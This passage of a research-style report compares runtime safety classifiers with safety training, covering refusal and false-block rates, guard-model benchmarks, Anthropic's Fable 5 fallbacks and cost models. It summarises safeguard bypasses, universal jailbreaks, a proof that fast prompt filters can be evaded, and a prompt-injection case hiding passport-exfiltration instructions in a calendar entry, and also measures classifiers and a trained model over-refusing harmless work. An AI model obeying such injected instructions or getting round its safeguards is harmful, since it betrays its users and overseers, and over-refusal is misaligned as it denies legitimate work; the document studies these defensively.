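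The final design's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025. The test was a *shadow deployment*, which normally means the system only logs what it would block. The rate includes any flagged queries that were harmful, so the rate of false blocks may be lower. As with the first classifiers, an average this low doesn't rule out a much higher rate for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did.

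The evidence that the final design is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. Attackers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 queries. They would have found 1.7 on average at the two-classifier cascade's rate, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The computing savings are much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

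### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $e$ is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

In the two-classifier cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433, less than half the cost of using the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of the average cost, so escalating fewer exchanges would save little.

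The probe removes most of the first-stage compute. It escalated 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average compute is about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. Almost all the remaining compute is in the second stage, so halving the escalation rate would nearly halve the total.

A cascade can tolerate many false alarms in its first stage because they use extra compute instead of causing refusals. With 5.5% of traffic escalated and 0.05% refused, the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives. But it can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. If the first stage catches only 80%, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, even with a perfect second stage. Designers therefore set the first stage's threshold low.

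Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed a similar cascade at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble legitimate security work, which makes false blocks hard to avoid. The probe's score alone determines the result when it falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and a language model classifies the cases in between.

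The best probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe that sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. By the cascade formula, this costs about a twelfth as much as sending every case to Flash. Another setting also had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies it sent Flash about 2% of cases.

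Probes trained on short prompts classified long ones poorly until Kramár and colleagues changed how the probes combine scores from different parts of the text. But their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini to detect cyber misuse.

### Two refusal rates for the older design

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, while Sharma and colleagues report a rise of 0.38 percentage points. The two figures come from different systems and measurements.

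The 0.073% comes from a new version of the older design, with a different output classifier and rules that covered more kinds of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues set the new version's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a stricter limit on false blocks than the earlier study used. They then measured refusals on live traffic in the first week after deployment. The 0.38 points comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too small to measure such low rates precisely. At a refusal rate of 0.073%, it would contain about four refusals.

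The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic's post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the newer version of the older design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the two systems guarded different models with different traffic.

### How well open guard models work

Developers who build on someone else's closed model can't read its activations, but they can add an open guard model that reads text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and 5,000 sets of model output. Three large language models labelled each text as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people reviewed some cases.

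The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine *precision* (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and *recall* (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags).

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
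| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

The smaller YuFeng-XGuard was as good as the larger one on prompts but almost eight points worse on the models' written reasoning. A small guard may therefore be enough for prompts but inadequate for harder material. Size is also a poor guide to performance across different models, since Llama Guard 4 had the most parameters in this table and the lowest scores.

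An F1 score doesn't show how many of the errors are false blocks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 had 90.1% precision and 77.5% recall on XSTest, which checks whether systems confuse safe prompts with unsafe ones. About a tenth of the prompts it flagged were harmless, and it missed more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 did better, with 95.2% precision and 80.0% recall. In everyday use, where harmful requests are rare, a much larger share of flagged prompts would be harmless.

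A fast guard can still be accurate. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares small classifiers that run on a specialised chip. Two took about 22 milliseconds per check, but one wrongly flagged 35.7% of 238 harmless prompts and the other only 0.4%. The more accurate one was the paper's own system, and the test prompts were of the kind it was built for, so its advantage might be smaller on other prompts.

Separate guard models also take up memory. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), running Llama Guard 4 alongside the main model required a second graphics processor. The main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, fewer than the guard. For a large commercial model, the added hardware would be a much smaller share of the total.

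### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Published accuracy figures can greatly overstate how well guard models work, because the models often do worse on prompts unlike their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and found that one scored 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public benchmark prompts. That model may have learned the style of the benchmarks or been trained on their prompts. Two other models sometimes wrote harmful content when they were supposed to classify it.

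In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this problem with probes trained on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. In the usual test, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin also tested the probes on one dataset at a time after training them on the others.

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, so its chance of misranking a pair rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four main models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on unfamiliar datasets.

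This is partly because probes can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Many datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can score well by treating anything formatted like an office email as harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

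A guard that does worse on unfamiliar inputs may miss more harm, block more harmless requests or both. Developers can bring one error rate back down by moving the threshold, but this raises the other. Anthropic's measurements on live traffic avoid part of this problem because they count refusals among the requests users send. They show much less about missed harm, since nobody knows how many harmful requests got through.

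### Can a cheap filter be fully reliable?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models have no reliable prompt filter that is much faster than the model itself. They assume that the filter can test the model during training but cannot inspect its weights or activations, and that the filter must let ordinary prompts through.

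The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message so that reading it takes a set amount of computing. An attacker can create such a puzzle quickly. A model with enough computing can solve it and act on the hidden message, but a much faster filter cannot. The attacker can make the prompt look ordinary to any such filter, so the filter must either let these prompts through or block ordinary prompts as well.

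A second theorem covers filters that read answers, even those that use more computing power than the model, but it applies only when harm is hard to recognise. For example, a complex business plan might have harmful consequences that are not apparent from the text. If it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, a reliable output filter is easy to build.

The theorems show that failures can exist, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that attacks which once seemed artificial later caused real damage, as in the theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. The results rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The theorems don't conflict with Anthropic's results, since a filter can stop nearly all the attacks people try without stopping every possible one.

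The limit on prompt filters also doesn't directly apply to a probe, because a probe reads the main model's activations. If the model solves a puzzle that hides a request, its activations may reveal the request, but a simple probe may not detect it. A filter as powerful as the main model would also avoid the limit. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every exchange with a comparable model could double the computing cost, and Ball and colleagues point out that developers would then have to align the filter too.

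## How much performance do users lose when the same model runs behind safeguards?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers reduced performance very little on most coding and office tasks. In cybersecurity and most of biology, users got little more than the performance of an older, weaker model that answered in Fable's place. The losses then changed several times in three months as Anthropic adjusted the classifiers.

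### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on June 9, and the two have the same weights, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release. Fable 5 is for general use. Its new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and *distillation* (copying a model by training another on its answers). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations that defend important software.

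In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

Both versions went through the same safety training, so the pair offers a rare comparison in which any difference in scores comes from runtime enforcement. For the same reason, the comparison can't show how much performance the underlying model lost to safety training.

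The weapons classifiers in Anthropic's earlier tests refused about one query in 2,000. Fable's classifiers cover much more, and Anthropic said in its launch post that under 5% of sessions have a fallback. The two rates are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic acknowledged that the new safeguards would catch harmless requests, and said it had made them broad to release the model quickly.

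### What Anthropic measured

Scores in the table are percentages, except for ExploitBench, where the score is the average number of steps the model completed, out of 16, towards a working attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A dash means Anthropic published no separate score for Fable.

| Domain | Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
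| Fixing software | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Using office and business tools | Toolathlon | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | 10.75 | – | 5.56 |
| Biology data analysis | BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1 | – | 40.0 |
| Laboratory methods | Protocol troubleshooting | 66.7 | – | 59.6 |
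| Chemistry | Organic chemistry | 90.1 | – | 86.2 |

Fable kept 10.8 points of Mythos 5's 11.1-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, but only 1.6 points of its 5.3-point lead on Terminal-Bench. In cybersecurity, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, and Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry also went to Opus 4.8, so Opus's scores are the best guide to the performance Fable's users received in those fields.

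Some of these losses are intended. For example, a general user cannot get help attacking a browser, which is a constraint cost in the terms used earlier. Other losses come from imprecise enforcement. Anthropic found that Fable did worse on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, because the classifiers flagged the images, even though reading a chart about cells is no more dangerous than reading any other chart.

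For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic also reports that Opus took over in 20.9% of Fable's trials. By the blended-score formula, a loss of 3.7 points over all trials implies a loss of about 18 points (3.7/0.209) on the rerouted ones. Yet Opus trails Mythos by only 5.3 points on the whole test. Mythos may have an unusually large advantage on the rerouted tasks, or Opus may have struggled to continue work that another model had begun. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since the 95% margin of error for the difference in scores is about 4.5 points if we treat each model's 445 trials as independent.

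The published scores for Mythos and Fable on OfficeQA Pro, a test of financial documents, are not a fair comparison because the models received the documents in different formats. Mythos scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the documents as text, and Fable scored 57.9% when the software company Databricks gave it the documents as images. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% with the same text set-up and 48.1% with the same image set-up, so the difference in format is enough to explain the gap between Mythos and Fable.

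### How to score a refusal

Because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, independent benchmark testers scored only Fable and could not measure the tax directly. They had to decide what score to give Fable when a classifier stopped it.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm that evaluated Fable before its release, let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions and counted those answers toward Fable's score. Opus answered about 8% of tasks in the firm's index of ten tests, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Opus answered 9%, and Fable scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus alone. In Anthropic's tests without tools, Mythos beat Opus by 9.2 points on this exam. If the gap was similar on the flagged questions, rerouting them lowered Fable's score by only about 0.8 points.

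Vals AI, another testing firm, also ran Fable with Opus as the fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives an overall score of 75.15%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score drops only to 74.92% when every refusal counts as a failure, which suggests that hardly any of the tasks in the overall index triggered the classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

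We can estimate how many GPQA questions the classifiers stopped. The two scores differ only on flagged questions that Opus answered correctly, so

$$93.18 - 55.56 = 37.62 = f \times F_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $f$ is the flagged share and $F_{\text{flagged}}$ is Opus's accuracy on those questions. Opus alone appears to score 92.42% on the full test, judging by Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*. If it was equally accurate on the flagged questions, the classifiers stopped about 41% of the test. Even if Fable would have answered all of those correctly, the fallback cost it at most 3.1 points. A developer without a fallback lost about 38.

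| How the tester treats a flagged task | What the score measures | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the fallback model's answer | What users of Anthropic's apps receive | 93.18% |
| Counts it as a failure | What a developer receives without a fallback | 55.56% |
| Leaves it out | Fable's ability on tasks the classifiers let through | About 94% (estimate) |
| Runs the model with fewer safeguards | The underlying model's ability | 94.1% (Mythos 5, tested by Anthropic) |

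To find the alignment tax, a tester must also know how Fable would have done on the flagged tasks, so neither of the first two scores measures it. Counting refusals as failures also means that a correct refusal to help an attacker lowers the score as much as a false block. That rule is reasonable for exam questions, which do little harm, but not for a test of offensive hacking.

Testing software now supports both approaches. Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets testers name one or more fallback models and records the refusal if every model in the chain refuses. According to the institute, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the fallback, so a refusal from the model itself still counts as its answer.

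### Why flagged tasks differ from the rest

Comparing Fable's scores on flagged and unflagged tasks can misstate the performance loss. The classifiers select tasks by subject, so the two groups may differ in difficulty and in how much the stronger model would have helped. For agents, task length also affects which tasks are flagged, because a longer task gives a classifier more chances to interrupt.

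Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, illustrates the problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates for Fable and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did not have Anthropic's safeguards:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6% | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The article also says that the classifiers stopped about 35% of tasks. That doesn't fit the pass rates. If $f$ is the share of diverted tasks, then

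$$22.8\,(1-f) + 17.6\,f = 22.0$$

which gives $f = 0.8/5.2$, or about 15%. With 35% diverted, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%. Rounding can't account for the difference. The 35% might refer to a different set of tasks, or the test might give some tasks more weight, but the discrepancy remains unresolved.

GPT-5.5 is still useful as a control. Its pass rate was slightly higher on all tasks than on the ones where Fable worked alone, so the diverted tasks were not harder for it. Its implied pass rate on the diverted tasks is about 25% if they made up 15% of the test, or 24% if they made up 35%. If Fable had stayed one point behind GPT-5.5 on those tasks too, it would have passed 23 to 24% of them instead of 17.6%. The fallback would then have lowered Fable's overall pass rate by about one point if 15% of tasks were diverted, or about two points if 35% were.

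### A limit that users could not see

The safeguard for AI development originally worked without a fallback. Fable still answered the request but with reduced abilities, which the *System Card* describes as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The safeguard targeted work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips because Anthropic was concerned that Fable might speed up other developers who build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards.

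Anthropic told users in its launch post that they would be notified when a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus. The post did not mention AI development, so an engineer could have received a worse answer from Fable without any sign that a safeguard had been applied. By June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with the same fallback to Opus that the other classifiers use.

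Testers can't detect a hidden limit by comparing the two usual scores, one that counts refusals as failures and one that includes a fallback model's answers. The two scores are identical because the model never refuses and no other model takes over. If a hidden limit lowers scores by 20 points on 5% of tasks, the overall score falls by one point. The logs show no interventions, so testers will conclude that the model is slightly weaker than it is. Only someone who can switch the limit off can discover the loss, and only Anthropic could do that for Fable.

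Early prototypes of the mechanism also caused repeated reasoning failures and behaviour that Anthropic's researchers described as apparent distress. They report that the version in the released model did not increase signs of distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

Even the visible fallbacks were easy for testers to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

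Fable's safeguards also reduced users' privacy, which no score measures. Anthropic required all users of the model, including businesses, to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could detect attacks and reduce false blocks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because this requirement would have exposed its private questions.

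### The broader cyber classifier in July

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had no access to Fable for nearly three weeks, until it returned on July 1.

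The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Many of these false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this buffer a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then gets answers only to requests within that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier release.

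Mercor, a company that tests AI systems on professional work, measured the effect. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June results, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares them with results from the re-release. APEX-SWE tests software integration (building and connecting systems) and observability (diagnosing faults from the data that running systems produce). APEX-Agents covers law, banking and consulting.

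| Test | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, all tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% | 45.3% |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | 42.5% |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging, where Fable's lead over Opus shrank from 26.4 points to 7.0. A drop that large implies that the new classifier rerouted about 73% of debugging tasks to Opus, assuming those tasks were typical and Opus did as well on them as it does alone. Mercor doesn't report the actual share. Office work was unaffected, even compared with the slightly higher APEX-Agents score of 45.0% that Mercor had published in June.

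The APEX-SWE result is good evidence that the classifier reduced performance. The June score has a margin of error of 6.2 points, and if the July score has a similar margin, a drop of more than about nine points is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic announced no other change to the model, and the drop occurred in the kind of work where the company had predicted more false blocks. However, the comparison measures only the tax added since June, because the June version already had classifiers.

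It is harder to judge how much safety users gained in exchange. According to Anthropic, the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Fable. In one case, Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model the company tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, blocking that technique prevented little harm directly. But the new classifier helped end a suspension in which users had lost far more than ten points of performance.

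### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, including questions about lab results and symptoms. On HealthBench Professional, which consists of conversations about clinical work, Mythos 5 scored 66.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%. If every such conversation had gone to Opus, Fable's users would have lost 9.1 points.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reported that an updated classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Researchers had rewritten the classifier's constitution to specify in more detail which harmless uses were exempt. They also consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

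The remaining fallbacks mainly affected specialists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A student might therefore have noticed a large improvement that a virologist would not have seen at all.

The fallback model for flagged requests had also changed by August, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A better fallback lowers the tax even if the classifier flags the same requests, because users lose less performance each time a request is rerouted. However, Anthropic needs the fallback to remain weak in the restricted field, because rerouting provides less protection as the fallback gets closer to Fable's ability there. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable than Fable in biology.

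### A new version in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), each test has one score that counts the fallback models' work and another that counts every fallback-assisted task as a failure:

| Test | With fallback | Assisted tasks as failures | Assisted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 |
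| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | Not given |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 |

SRE Bench is named for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Fallback models worked on 74% of its tasks, which is consistent with Mercor's finding that safeguards affected fault diagnosis most. Converting the percentages into task counts shows that Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 on which a fallback model helped (16%). Tasks that resemble cyberattacks may be harder, so this gap does not measure the performance lost by falling back.

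On Terminal-Bench, fallback models were used in 8.6% of tasks, compared with 20.9% of trials in Anthropic's June test. The safeguards may have become more precise for this kind of work, but the tester, set-up and model also changed, so the figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from the classifiers.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) also noticed an improvement. In *Agents on Rails*, they gave Fable 5.1 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, as many as Opus 5, and they remarked that it "does security work now". However, Vals AI found that refusals were still frequent on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity.

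The limits on AI development still seem to allow other work in that field. Vals AI also ran Fable 5.1 on five tasks in which models do their own research on language models. It scored 35.03%, and Opus 5 scored 32.10%. If Opus had taken over all the work, Fable would have been unlikely to lead by about three points, except by chance.

Some fallback models have their own safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists them for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as well as for the Fable models. The fallback model's classifiers can therefore also block a request that Fable's classifiers stopped, leaving the user with no answer.

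### Changing the tax without retraining the model

Anthropic made its June, July and August changes to Fable 5 without announcing any change to the model's weights. It had to retrain classifiers, but these are much smaller than the main model, and the July one was ready in less than three weeks. If the same caution had been part of Fable's safety training, Anthropic would have had to retrain the main model to reverse it and check that the model's other skills hadn't degraded.

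Separate classifiers also let a developer set different limits for different users, whereas safety training puts the same refusals into every copy of the weights. Mythos users could do security work that Fable users could not, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable with the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology ones.

This flexibility let Anthropic use broad classifiers, which raised what Leike calls the performance tax but lowered the time-to-deployment tax. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Users outside the restricted fields clearly benefited, since they got a stronger model earlier and rarely triggered a fallback. Biologists gained little from the early release, because their questions went to Opus, which they could already use.

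The same flexibility makes the tax unpredictable. A company that chose Fable in June to diagnose server faults would have found it much less useful in July, even though its name and price had not changed. Published scores also go out of date when the classifiers change. A score for Fable is hard to interpret without its date, the rule for counting refusals and the name of the fallback model.

Changing a classifier's threshold can reduce false blocks only by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic describes the August update as an improvement in accuracy and says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research. But its announcement gives only the reduction in fallbacks, not the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers miss. Part of the 85% reduction could therefore have come from missing more dangerous requests.

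## When is runtime enforcement cheaper than training, and when is it dearer?

Runtime enforcement has a lower alignment tax than safety training when it rarely interferes with legitimate requests, or when the fallback is nearly as good as the main model. Training has a lower tax when a filter would have to flag a large share of legitimate work to match its safety.

### Comparing at the same level of safety

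Either approach can usually achieve more safety with a higher tax, so its tax means little unless the level of safety is also given. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, whose scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves three standard deviations apart, guards a model that would otherwise answer every harmful request, and each false block loses 20 points. Suppose also that safety training could cut harmful answers to 10% at an average loss of 2 points, or to 1% at an average loss of 3 points.

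| Harmful requests that succeed | False blocks by the classifier | Average loss with the classifier | Average loss with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.9 points | 2 points |
| 1% | 25% | 5 points | 3 points |

The classifier has a lower alignment tax than training at the looser level (10%), but its tax is two-thirds higher than training's at the stricter level (1%). Comparing the classifier at 10% with training at 1% would hide this reversal, because the classifier's tax at 10% is less than a third of training's at 1%.

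A fair comparison also has to test both systems against equally determined attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries. Attacks written for Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. Test length matters too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defence leaked information in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds.

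Even the choice of judge can decide whether two systems count as equally safe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training the small model Qwen3-4B, both using a guard model's verdicts as a reward. The first rewarded only safety. The second also rewarded helpful answers and penalised refusals. These are the results in the model's reasoning mode:

| Training | Safe answers, first judge | Safe answers, second judge | Refusals | Graduate-level science |
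|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Safety reward only | 100% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 53.1% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 51.2% |

The second method avoids nearly all the refusals and loses almost no safety according to the first judge, but it loses 16 points of safety according to the second. The science test doesn't help in choosing between the two methods, because the model that refused almost everything in the safety test got the higher science score. A fair comparison therefore needs both ability tests and a shared set of harmless requests that resemble what users ask.

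### Head-to-head evidence

Few studies seem to measure safety, usefulness and compute use for both approaches on the same base model, and the closest ones each leave something out. Sharma and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's first classifiers, described earlier, compared trained and runtime safety directly but measured only safety.

The Gemini experiments come close to a full comparison. In the scenario below, a calendar entry contains hidden instructions to send the attacker the user's passport number. The attacker's software keeps rewriting the instructions based on how the defended model responds.

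| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | None | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Warning in the prompt | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Classifier that compares the response with the user's request | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Training | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Training and warning | 6.2% |

Both runtime defences did far better than training here, although the warning can only steer the model, not block anything. Training did better in other tests. It reduced the same attack's success rate from 99.8% to 53.6% when the instructions were in an email, and it stopped nearly all attacks using strings of random characters. The base models also differ, and the researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language.

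It is less clear how much these defenses reduce the model's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 ranked alongside other leading models on a public leaderboard after the training, but this doesn't show how it would have ranked without the training. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would also obstruct a user who wanted to send a passport number to a travel agent. Attack success rates can also mislead on their own, as one of the other classifiers shows. Attacks developed against it succeeded less than 15% of the time on Gemini 2.0, although some written for the undefended model succeeded up to 68% of the time. In an earlier test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same type of classifier wrongly flagged 82% of harmless email summaries.

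Training did better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper that tested command-line agents by hiding malicious instructions in files and other material they had to read. Meta SecAlign, the trained defence described earlier, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

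Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two runtime controls, Progent and CaMeL, which check each command against a policy derived from the user's request. Neither measurably reduced attacks on any of five models, and the Progent version cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 54% to 17%. These were simplified versions for free-form commands, so the original systems may do better. The runtime controls were tested on different models from the trained defence, Meta SecAlign, and the results for Meta SecAlign don't include task completion. Li and Zhao's earlier tests suggest that Meta SecAlign reduces task completion only slightly.

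A runtime check has a clearer advantage when the rule is mechanical. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, filtering the output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Combined defences that relied on the model's own judgement made leaks less severe but did not prevent them all.

### Using both

Most developers can use both runtime enforcement and safety training. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) compared a safety-trained Llama model with an unaligned one under several runtime defences, and attacks succeeded less often against the trained model under every defence. In the Gemini experiments, the trained model with the warning also did better than the older model with the warning, though the change of model may explain part of the difference.

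Combining safety training with runtime enforcement gives less protection than it would if the two layers failed independently. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests the model would refuse than of those it would answer. Suppose a trained model answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of harmful requests overall. If their failures were independent, 1% would get through. If the filter catches only half of the requests the model would answer, 5% get through. A developer who uses both layers may therefore get much less protection than their separate test results suggest.

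### A break-even calculation

Suppose that both approaches reach the same level of safety. Training loses $d$ points on every request and has a one-off cost $K$, spread over the $N$ requests that the model serves before its next retraining. A runtime classifier flags a share $f$ of legitimate requests, each of which loses $L$ points, and it adds a computing cost $c$ to every request. To add points and money together, let $v$ be the value in dollars of one point on one request. Runtime enforcement is cheaper when

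$$v f L + c \;<\; v d + \frac{K}{N}$$

If the classifier is expensive to build, $K$ should be the retraining cost minus the cost of building it.

This example uses assumed figures. A point is worth a tenth of a cent per request, training loses half a point, and retraining costs \$200,000 spread over a billion requests. Each request costs one cent to answer, and the classifier adds 1% to that. In the first runtime case, the classifier wrongly refuses one in 2,000 legitimate requests, losing 80 points each time. In the second, it sends 8% of legitimate requests to a model that is 10 points weaker.

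| Approach | Average loss | Value of the loss, per million requests | Other costs, per million requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 points | \$500 | \$200 for retraining | \$700 |
| Runtime, rare false blocks | 0.04 points | \$40 | \$100 for computing | \$140 |
| Runtime, 8% rerouted | 0.8 points | \$800 | \$100 for computing | \$900 |

When false blocks are rare, runtime enforcement costs a fifth as much as training, and most of that cost is computing. When the classifier reroutes 8% of requests to a fallback that is 10 points weaker, enforcement costs more than training. The two would cost the same if the classifier rerouted 6% of requests, or if the fallback were 7.5 points weaker. Even at 8%, enforcement would be cheaper if the model served fewer than 500 million requests before its next retraining, because training's one-off cost would be spread over fewer requests.

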